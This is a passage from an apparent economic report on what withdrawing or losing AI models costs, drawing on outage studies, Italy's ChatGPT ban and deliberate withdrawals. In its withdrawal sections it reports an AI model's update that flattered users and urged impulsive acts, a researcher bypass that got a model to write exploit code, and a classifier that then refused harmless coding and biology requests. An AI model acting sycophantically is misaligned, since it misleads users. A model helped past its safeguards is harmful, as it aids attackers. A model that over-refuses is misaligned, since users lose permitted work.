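Here λ is the sector's share of sales, A is the fraction of its services that remains, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the right-hand side becomes A^λ. The table applies the formula to an invented economy where AI services account for 1% of sales.

| Elasticity (σ) | Fall in output if half of AI services disappear | Fall in output if 90% disappear |
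|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 (Hulten's rule) | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 (very hard to replace) | 2.2% | 55% |

The elasticity makes little difference when the loss is small but an enormous difference when it is large. These falls in output apply only while the shortage lasts, so an 8.3% fall over 10 of a year's 250 working days would reduce that year's output by about 0.3%.

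The 55% figure is not a forecast, because the formula doesn't allow for a return to working without AI. With an elasticity below 1, it would reduce output to zero if the last AI service disappeared. Economies worked without these services a few years ago, so the damage must have some limit. The loss also depends on how quickly workers can move. In the same invented economy, at an elasticity of 0.5, a 90% fall in the AI sector's productivity would reduce output by 4.2% instead of 8.3% if workers could move at once to wherever they were most needed. Workers can't retrain that fast, so the 8.3% figure is the better guide to the first days.

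By Hulten's rule, the oil shocks of the 1970s cost 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi estimate the cost at 0.61% when they account for the rise in oil's share of sales.

Their results also suggest that Hulten's rule probably overstates the loss if one developer has to withdraw its model while its competitors keep running, since companies within a sector are usually easy to replace with one another. The rule probably understates the loss if a shared fault disables most models together, because different sectors tend to be hard to substitute for each other. This understatement would grow as AI spread to every industry, because customers could no longer avoid the shortage by buying goods made without AI. The rule also understates the loss of free services, which add nothing to sales.

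### Do losses shrink before they reach customers?

Companies that lose an AI system may lose a lot of activity without losing much finished output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub programmers who adopted AI coding tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects programmers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

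Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. If removing the tools exactly reversed these gains, the losses would shrink in the same way.

| Stage | Gain after adopting AI tools | Loss if removal exactly reverses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 64% |
| Projects | 50% | 33% |
| Releases | 30% | 23% |

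The percentages in the last column are smaller because they are measured against the higher output that programmers reached with AI. On this reasoning, a company that priced a removal by the drop in code written would overstate its loss of finished software nearly threefold. Customers might lose even less, since total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in the app stores studied.

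These figures have limitations. The study measured what happened when programmers gained the tools, not when they lost them. The 180% figure for commits includes the contribution of agents that work alone, but the 30% figure for releases does not, because the researchers could not measure it. The study also excludes most software that companies write for their own use, where a removal could do much of its damage.

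Removing a system could also do more damage than simply reversing the gains from adoption would suggest. To explain their results, Demirer and colleagues used a formula of the same form as Baqaee and Farhi's, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage. With these values, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by only 43%, but halving it lowers output by 46%, almost as much as the code itself fell. Reviewers can't keep up with that much extra code, whereas a shortage leaves them with too little to review.

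The result that applies depends on what the company has done since it adopted AI. If it still has more code than its reviewers can handle, a removal cuts that surplus first, and the reversal in the table is a fair guide. If it has hired reviewers or dismissed programmers until review keeps pace with coding again, it has no surplus, so most of the loss will reach the next stage. Demirer and colleagues fitted their formula to gains from autocomplete and call it highly stylised, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two cases.

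### When the old staff and skills have gone

The benefit a company gained by adopting a model can be a poor guide to what it will lose if the model is removed. Suppose a call centre has 100 workers who answer 1,000 customers a day. It adopts an AI model and then needs only 60 workers to answer the same number. It saves 40 salaries. If the model disappears, the remaining workers can answer only 600 customers a day. The company loses the business of up to 400 customers a day, which may be worth far more than the salaries it saved.

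The fallback in the cost equation is now worth less. On the day the company adopted the model, 100 trained people could have taken over. A year later there are 60, and some may have forgotten how to handle the cases the model took from them. The company can hire replacements, but it has to find and train them while customers wait. An estimate made when a model is new can therefore become too low, even if the model and its number of users stay the same.

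Programs written with the model's help still run after a removal, and manuals it translated are still usable. A company that used AI mainly to produce things like these will therefore lose less at first than one that needs a new answer for every customer. None of the studies discussed here measured how quickly people lose skills or how long companies take to restore them, so any figure for the cost of lost skills is a guess.

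### A worked example and the break-even rule

In this example with invented numbers, a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a model that 20 million people use for work. If the developer withdraws the model, its users will need 10 working days to recover. During that time, each user loses $4 a day if a substitute model is available, or $30 a day if not. Switching costs add another $2 billion. The example leaves out cascades.

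| | With a substitute | Without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per user per day | $4 | $30 |
| Loss for 20 million users over 10 days | $0.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Switching costs | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total cost | $2.8 billion | $8 billion |

The average consumer in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey wanted about $4 a day to give up every AI tool, so a loss of $30 a day is plausible only for people whose work depends heavily on the model. Measurements from actual outages would give a better estimate of this loss than a guess.

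Halving the recovery time would save $3 billion without a substitute but only $0.4 billion with one, because switching then accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost. Switching costs are also easy to underestimate. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* cites research by Flyvbjerg and Budzier, which found that one in six large computer projects costs about three times its budget. If one-sixth of the $2 billion tripled and the rest stayed on budget, switching would cost about $2.7 billion.

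Whether the removal is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose the fault could cause $100 billion of harm. Removing the model pays if:

> reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the removal

Dividing the cost of the removal by the cost of the harm gives the break-even reduction in the probability of harm. The removal has to lower that probability by more than 2.8 percentage points if customers have a substitute, and by more than 8 if they don't. If it would lower the probability from 6% to 1%, the expected benefit is $5 billion, and the developer should withdraw the model only if customers have a substitute.

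Whether a removal is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the probability of harm, not on how high that probability is. If criminals have already copied the weights, withdrawing the hosted version may reduce the probability only slightly, however likely the harm is. The size of the harm matters just as much. If the fault could cause $10 billion of harm instead of $100 billion, the break-even points would rise to 28 and 80 percentage points.

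The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than that to avoid a catastrophe, and for them the break-even points are too high. The rule also assumes the decision must be made now, so it leaves out any value in waiting to learn more about the fault.

It also compares removal only with doing nothing. Suppose a filter that costs customers $500 million would cut the probability of harm by 3 percentage points. If a substitute exists, withdrawing the model would cost $2.3 billion more than the filter, so it would be worth the extra money only if it cut the probability by at least 2.3 points more than the filter does.

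## What do AI outages and bans show about the cost of losing access?

People who adopt an AI model usually differ from people who don't. They may already be faster workers, or have jobs that suit the model better, so comparing the two groups can't show what the model is worth. An outage or a sudden ban avoids much of this problem, because everyone loses access at the same moment without choosing to. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment*. They compare what people did after losing access to what the same people did shortly before, or to what similar people did elsewhere, and treat the difference as the effect of losing the model.

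These experiments measure the first hours of a removal better than its later months. Someone who expects ChatGPT back by the afternoon can do other work until then, but in a longer removal the loss per day may rise or fall. Users of a suspended model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, may not know whether to wait or switch to another model. In the cost equation, outages help estimate the daily loss per user, but they provide almost no evidence about switching costs, because few companies rebuild their software over a two-hour interruption.

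### How often AI services fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of incidents at 30 AI providers from 1 January 2025 to 12 October 2026. For the 17 companies that develop general-purpose models, Wu counted 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and 24 hours. That is slightly more than one a day across the industry, with an average length of about 3.6 hours. Three companies account for most of them:

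| Developer | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours |

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, found the same contrast in older data on eight services from three providers, with ChatGPT failing less often than Claude but taking longer to recover. They also found that OpenAI was better at stopping a failure in one of its services from affecting the others.

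Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies by reliability. Wu checked the incidents against the companies' own status pages and reports, so a company that discloses small problems will appear to fail more often. A disruption may also mean slow answers or errors for some customers while others notice nothing.

Outages also call for different repairs than removals do. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) lists how operators responded to 156 incidents at an AI inference service between April and June 2025. They restarted machines in 9% of cases and redirected requests to working machines in about 4%. Both measures restore the same model, so neither helps if the model itself is dangerous.

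### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns. The ban is the longest natural experiment of its kind with good data, but ChatGPT was then an early product. It had been public for about four months, and programmers used it mainly by copying questions and code into a chat window.

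Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied 36,358 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the last Monday to Thursday before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the first Monday to Thursday after it. They then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy, to largely cancel out anything that affected all four, such as the approach of Easter.

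The study found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of Italian developers' work. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The benefit shrank later in the week. More experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 2%.

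Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave novices code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. Their measure of experience is crude, because they counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

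An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reached a very different conclusion. In it, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. They studied just over 8,000 users, and the 50% drop was only in releases of finished software, which are rare. The chance that a developer released something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity did not change significantly. The 2024 version replaced this result, so the 50% figure is a poor basis for estimating what a removal would cost.

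In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban and did find a loss. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Productivity, measured as the sum of new projects, commits and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% among Italian developers during the ban and returned to normal once it ended. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Italian developers also took up fewer programming languages that were new to them, though this result was less certain.

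The two studies therefore disagree about novices. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to reveal the effect on software development, which runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their weekly figures weaken this explanation, because the fall was already 7.9% in the first week and there was no significant fall in the second or third. The choice of comparison countries and measures probably matters too. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did in a week.

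The overall results are easier to reconcile because both studies are compatible with a small average loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the share of developers who produced something on a given day.

Neither team knew who used ChatGPT, so the loss among people who relied on it could be much larger than that average. If a quarter of Italian developers used it, a 6.4% fall across all of them would mean a fall of about 26% among users. But about 90% of the activity that Bonabi and colleagues counted was commits, and Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that a fall in commits can overstate the loss of finished software.

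Some Italians also kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide where a user is. Many employers prohibit these tools, so evading the ban may have been easier at home than at work. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, also remained available during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. Switching to Copilot could explain the smaller fall, but the two figures are statistically similar, so they saw no evidence of substantial switching.

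A ban on the AI tools of 2026 could do more damage than Italy's ban did. Agents now write and test code, so a novice who loses access to one may lose working code rather than bad advice. The Italian results are mainly useful as a warning about method, because two careful studies of the same event, using data from the same website, disagreed about whether novices gained or lost.

### New software is delayed while finished software keeps running

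Wu used the outage registry to distinguish people who need AI to build software from software that needs AI to run. The study covers automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money and contracts. The ledger records when a trader releases a new program and what the program does afterwards.

On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of traders who released a new program fell by about a third. It was down by a similar amount two days later and rebounded on the third day. According to Wu, an outage holds up both programs in final testing, which are due that day, and programs still being written, which are due a day or two later. Programs already running traded as usual. They have to act within milliseconds, so they can't wait for a hosted language model, which can take several seconds to answer.

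These results support the earlier point that a company loses less at first if it uses AI mainly to write programs than if it needs a new answer for every customer.

Workers may also keep some of the benefit of AI after losing access to it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and others which found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, which suggests that they had learned from it. Staff may therefore not always lose skills when they work with AI, although people who let a model do a whole task may learn less than people who read its suggestions and write their own replies.

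### Why a fall in share trading is not a loss of the same size

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on the chatbot. They found eight large outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

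Trading volume began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage. Investors were probably using ChatGPT to interpret information before deciding what to trade, because volume should have dropped at once if they had been using it to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies that had just published news, and stronger among professional investors than private ones. A very short outage may therefore cost little, because people can act for a while on what they have already read.

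*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined private investors' trading during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each five-minute period of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, and found that trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The sample contained 2,340 shares that private investors trade often, so the effect on other shares could differ. If some investors switched to another AI tool, these falls would also understate the effect of losing AI entirely.

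The 10% and 5.6% figures don't measure economic damage. If one investor sells a share to another for $50 and it later falls to $45, the buyer bears a $5 loss that the seller would otherwise have borne. If an outage had prevented the sale, the two together would have been no poorer, and they would have saved the fees. Trading creates value when it helps people raise cash, spread their risks or move prices closer to what companies are worth, but investors can often make those trades later the same day.

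Studies differ on whether the missing trades would have been useful. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI's help made share prices more informative in the long run, which would make losing it harmful. A study by He found that outages had benefits: the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell narrowed by 2.5%, and a measure of price swings over five minutes fell by 9%. The study's proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many private investors similar answers, which leads them to trade in the same direction and overreact, and that an outage interrupts this. An estimate that counted each missing trade as a loss could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

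### People who would not work without AI

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to give up all language models for four working days. The ten people who completed the study were six students, a junior software developer, an English teacher, a DJ and an online content creator. Participants wrote diary entries whenever they wanted to use a model, 200 in all, and gave an interview afterwards.

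Most of the problems participants described would not appear in a count of finished tasks, partly because some work still got done but took longer or was of lower quality. Some participants put work off until the study ended. One sent a professor emails in less polished English. Another rescheduled work or did overtime because finding material took longer than expected. Several found searching the web tiring and felt awkward about asking colleagues for help.

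The participants also reported benefits, such as understanding their work better when they had to reason through it themselves and feeling that the results were their own. Two found that people gave more useful help than the models had. Oh and colleagues did not measure output and had no comparison group, so these accounts can't be used to estimate a daily loss in dollars. They recruited people who already depended heavily on language models, and the participants knew they would regain access after four days.

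One student said she would not have joined in a week when she had a programming assignment. A much larger study had the same difficulty. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to find out how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It recruited 57 open-source programmers, let them choose their own tasks, randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and compared the times.

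In February 2026, METR reported that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part. They did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

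The tasks METR could not measure are the ones for which losing AI would cost most. Among those it could measure, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include no effect, though METR thinks they probably understate the time saved. In the earlier study, which used early-2025 tools, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

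Refusing the money is some evidence of what access is worth. A developer who turns down $50 an hour only because half the work must be done without AI values avoiding that condition at more than $50 an hour. Over a working day, this is far more than the $30 the worked example uses for a user with no substitute. But some people may have declined because the pay was lower than the $150 an hour METR paid in its earlier study, or because recording their time was too much trouble. These developers are also unusually skilled, and they were asked to give up every AI tool rather than a single model, as were the consumers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey.

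### When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, so switching from one to another was no help. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' own records of these failures, which were mentioned earlier in connection with Cursor. Claude and Grok began to have problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time. ChatGPT followed at 10:43, and the last of the three had recovered by 1:07 p.m. Some users of Google's Gemini also reported errors, but Google did not confirm a widespread failure. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that morning that outages are common but that it is unusual for these three to fail together.

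OpenAI blamed its failure on a routing error, Anthropic on problems with its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to other companies that use the centre, without naming them. None of the three has said the failures were connected.

Chance could explain some of the overlap. In Wu's registry, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a disruption in progress for between 5% and 6% of the time. If their disruptions were unrelated, both companies would still have had one at the same time for about 48 hours over the registry's 650 days. A third company with a similar record would also have had a disruption during two or three of those hours. This is a rough calculation, because the registry includes partial disruptions, and failures as large as those of 3 September are rarer. Disruptions can also share a cause. Oh and colleagues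 note that in November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.

Even a second supplier that was still working would not have been enough by itself. Ticong points out that software connected to one company's API switches to another automatically only if programmers have set it up to do so. Otherwise, an engineer has to redirect it or wait for the original service to return. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*, Cursor blamed its problems on both Grok and Claude, although it offers models from several companies.

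Anthropic's errors affected several models, including Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, and most Claude models recovered before the more advanced ones. Customers who didn't need the most capable model could perhaps have moved to a smaller Claude model, with fewer changes to their software than switching to another company's model would require.

Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT, its largest number for ChatGPT in more than a year. This count can't be converted into a cost because it doesn't measure how much each user lost. For example, a student who complained twice adds more to the count than a call centre that was too busy to complain.

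## What happened when AI models already in use were withdrawn?

When a company or government withdraws a model on purpose, users may get an older version, a newer one or nothing, and they may not know how long the change will last. After an outage, by contrast, the company restores the same model as soon as it can. Of four deliberate withdrawals in 2025 and 2026, the quickest took OpenAI a day or two and the slowest took the US Defense Department more than seven months.

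### Two reversals over GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about their mental health.

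OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later. On 29 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users.

Few removals could be cheaper than OpenAI's rollback of its GPT‑4o update. The earlier version had served the same people a week before, and they had barely had time to get used to the new one. They also didn't have to do anything, because OpenAI chose the version for them. But the rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the faulty version's advice, such as resigning from a job. OpenAI also had more repairs to make. It said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction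 would carry more weight.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It did so because it considered GPT-5 the better model and wanted to spare users a confusing menu of older ones, not because GPT-4o had a fault. Many users objected because they missed GPT-4o's warmer style, and some had grown emotionally attached to it. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked about it mattered to them. Software that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept working throughout.

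GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests, but it was a poor substitute for people who valued GPT-4o's manner. A comparison of test scores might therefore have missed what users lost in August. Their complaints don't measure the total loss either, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to write about it. OpenAI could reverse its decision quickly, partly because it was still running GPT-4o for API customers.

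### How Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company announced the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would cut off all users. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality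 in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

O'Brien and colleagues call a ban on certain people a limit on users, and it normally doesn't affect other customers. This ban became a shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell the barred users from the rest. A developer that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, though companies with international staff would still have had to keep some employees from using the models.

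The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an AI newsletter's account of the dispute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon after.

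To get Fable 5 reinstated, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Did the bypass make Fable 5 dangerous?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

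Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics in its letter and described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing unusual. When it repeated the test, older models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

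If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely hindered attackers, because they could have used another model. Under the break-even rule, a withdrawal that barely reduces the probability of harm isn't worth even a modest cost.

The government's position looks stronger if officials were worried about what a better bypass might expose. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Only the safeguards keep ordinary users from those abilities. Nobody had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks, but Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that someone probably would eventually. A cautious official could see the Amazon report as an early sign of that. Anthropic could answer that its safeguards were unusually strong, and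 it reported that government testers agreed about both the old and the new safeguards.

Most public details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the risk look small. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the same report more harshly, calling the result information about how to carry out a cyberattack.

### What customers lost during the 19 days

The clearest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. On 14 June, more than 100 executives, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and created uncertainty in the market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the same outlet that companies had been using Mythos to find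 weaknesses and test their defences before attackers gained similar tools, and in her view the suspension left them less time to do so.

Just Security reported that allied governments lost access too, although many already relied on Mythos to check critical systems. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had directed US agencies to make sure no supplier could cut them off this way.

These are mostly lost opportunities, since none of the customers Bloomberg Government quoted described a service that had stopped working. The losses still matter because an attacker could exploit a weakness that Mythos 5 would have found in those weeks. But some organisations had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. If they could still use it, as Anthropic's promise about its other models implies, they lost less than these comments suggest.

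No public estimate of users' total loss seems to exist. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the effect on Anthropic's value. Its pessimistic forecast of what Anthropic would be worth after 90 days rose from about $627 billion during the ban to about $720 billion once the government lifted it, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's guesses about what investors would pay, so they don't measure losses to users such as hospitals or programmers.

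Estimating the users' loss would require knowing how many people had started to rely on Fable 5 and how much better it was than Opus 4.8 at their work. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably counts everyone who had access, many of whom may not have opened it in its first three days.

The suspension is a weak guide to removing a deeply embedded model, mainly because of those three days. Few companies would have finished testing Fable 5 by Friday evening, and even fewer would have rebuilt their software around it. Their prompts for older Claude models were probably still in place. For many customers, going back meant changing the model name in their software. In the cost equation, the fallback was worth almost as much as the model, and switching costs were close to zero.

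The result could have been very different if the order had come a year later and covered every Claude model. Customers would have had to switch to another company, a larger change than almost any in Kim's study. The suspension is better evidence of how fast a removal can start. Anthropic announced the shutdown the evening it received the order, even though the government had given it only verbal evidence of the risk.

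### The cost of false alarms after the return

Users still lost time to the new classifier after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic reported that it blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so the new classifier added to delays users already faced.

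Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 was worse than before, that it refused basic questions in biology and that it was more restricted in coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier targeted cybersecurity, so it may not have caused some of these refusals. Users also complained about limits on how much they could use Fable 5 without paying extra. Those limits were a pricing decision, so they shouldn't be counted in the cost of the suspension.

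A small daily cost can eventually exceed the cost of a short suspension. Suppose a million programmers each send 50 requests a day to Fable 5, and the new classifier wrongly diverts one request in 100. If each mistake wastes a dollar's worth of time, the programmers lose $500,000 a day. Suppose also that the suspension cost each of them $4 per working day, the figure used in the earlier example for people with a substitute. Over its 12 working days, they would have lost $48 million. The classifier's mistakes would cost them as much in 96 working days, or less than five months.

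These numbers are invented, and the true cost depends on the share of requests wrongly diverted, which Anthropic didn't give in its announcement. Anthropic also promised to reduce the false alarms, which would reduce the daily loss. Still, an estimate that stopped at 1 July would omit this part of the cost.

### What Claude did for the US Defense Department

The Pentagon's removal of Claude began with a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using them for all lawful purposes.

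Claude was by then part of the department's daily work. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company approved for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. For much of the time since, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to operate on those systems. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025.

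One of Claude's main uses was in Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Claude and other models then worked on this data, for example to identify possible military targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

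Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon, so nobody had to disconnect it from one, but they did have to replace it in many tasks. Programmers wrote software with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and developers had built agents to search large amounts of data. A Reuters report in Air Force Times said Palantir had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for Maven and would have to rebuild parts of the platform.

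### Minutes to swap a model, months to replace it

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The magazine estimated that the swap would take minutes but that retraining people would take much longer. A replacement model also has to pass security reviews before anyone can use it on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

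People also have to learn what kinds of errors the new model makes. Kahn worried that staff would trust the replacement too much at first, because they would still be checking for the kinds of errors Claude made. The risk is greatest for people who had built the most elaborate workflows. The loss is hard to measure because the work still gets done on time.

The most widely repeated estimate for the removal, 18 months, comes from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security. He told Reuters that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributed the figure to people inside the department and applied it to all of Claude's workflows. Capacity appears to have taken the figure from the Reuters report, so the two articles probably repeat the same estimate.

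The department claimed to have finished in less than half that time. It may have hurried the certification, or moved some work to systems that already had approval. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and xAI, the maker of Grok, had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in lawful situations. Stopping the use of Claude is also easier than putting a certified replacement in place for everything it did, and Saunders's estimate was for the replacement.

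### Why some staff dragged their feet

Many of the people who had to carry out the removal disagreed with it. Staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Some went back to searching large data sets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

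Others deliberately delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were moving slowly because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

Delay can make sense when a removal may not be permanent. If a unit would spend $1 million replacing Claude and sees a 40% chance of a settlement, waiting saves it an expected $400,000, minus the expected cost of rushing later if there is no settlement. Contractors had a similar choice between moving quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Keeping that option open also costs money, because someone has to maintain software for a model that may never return.

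Some companies stood to lose less. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

### When did the removal start and finish?

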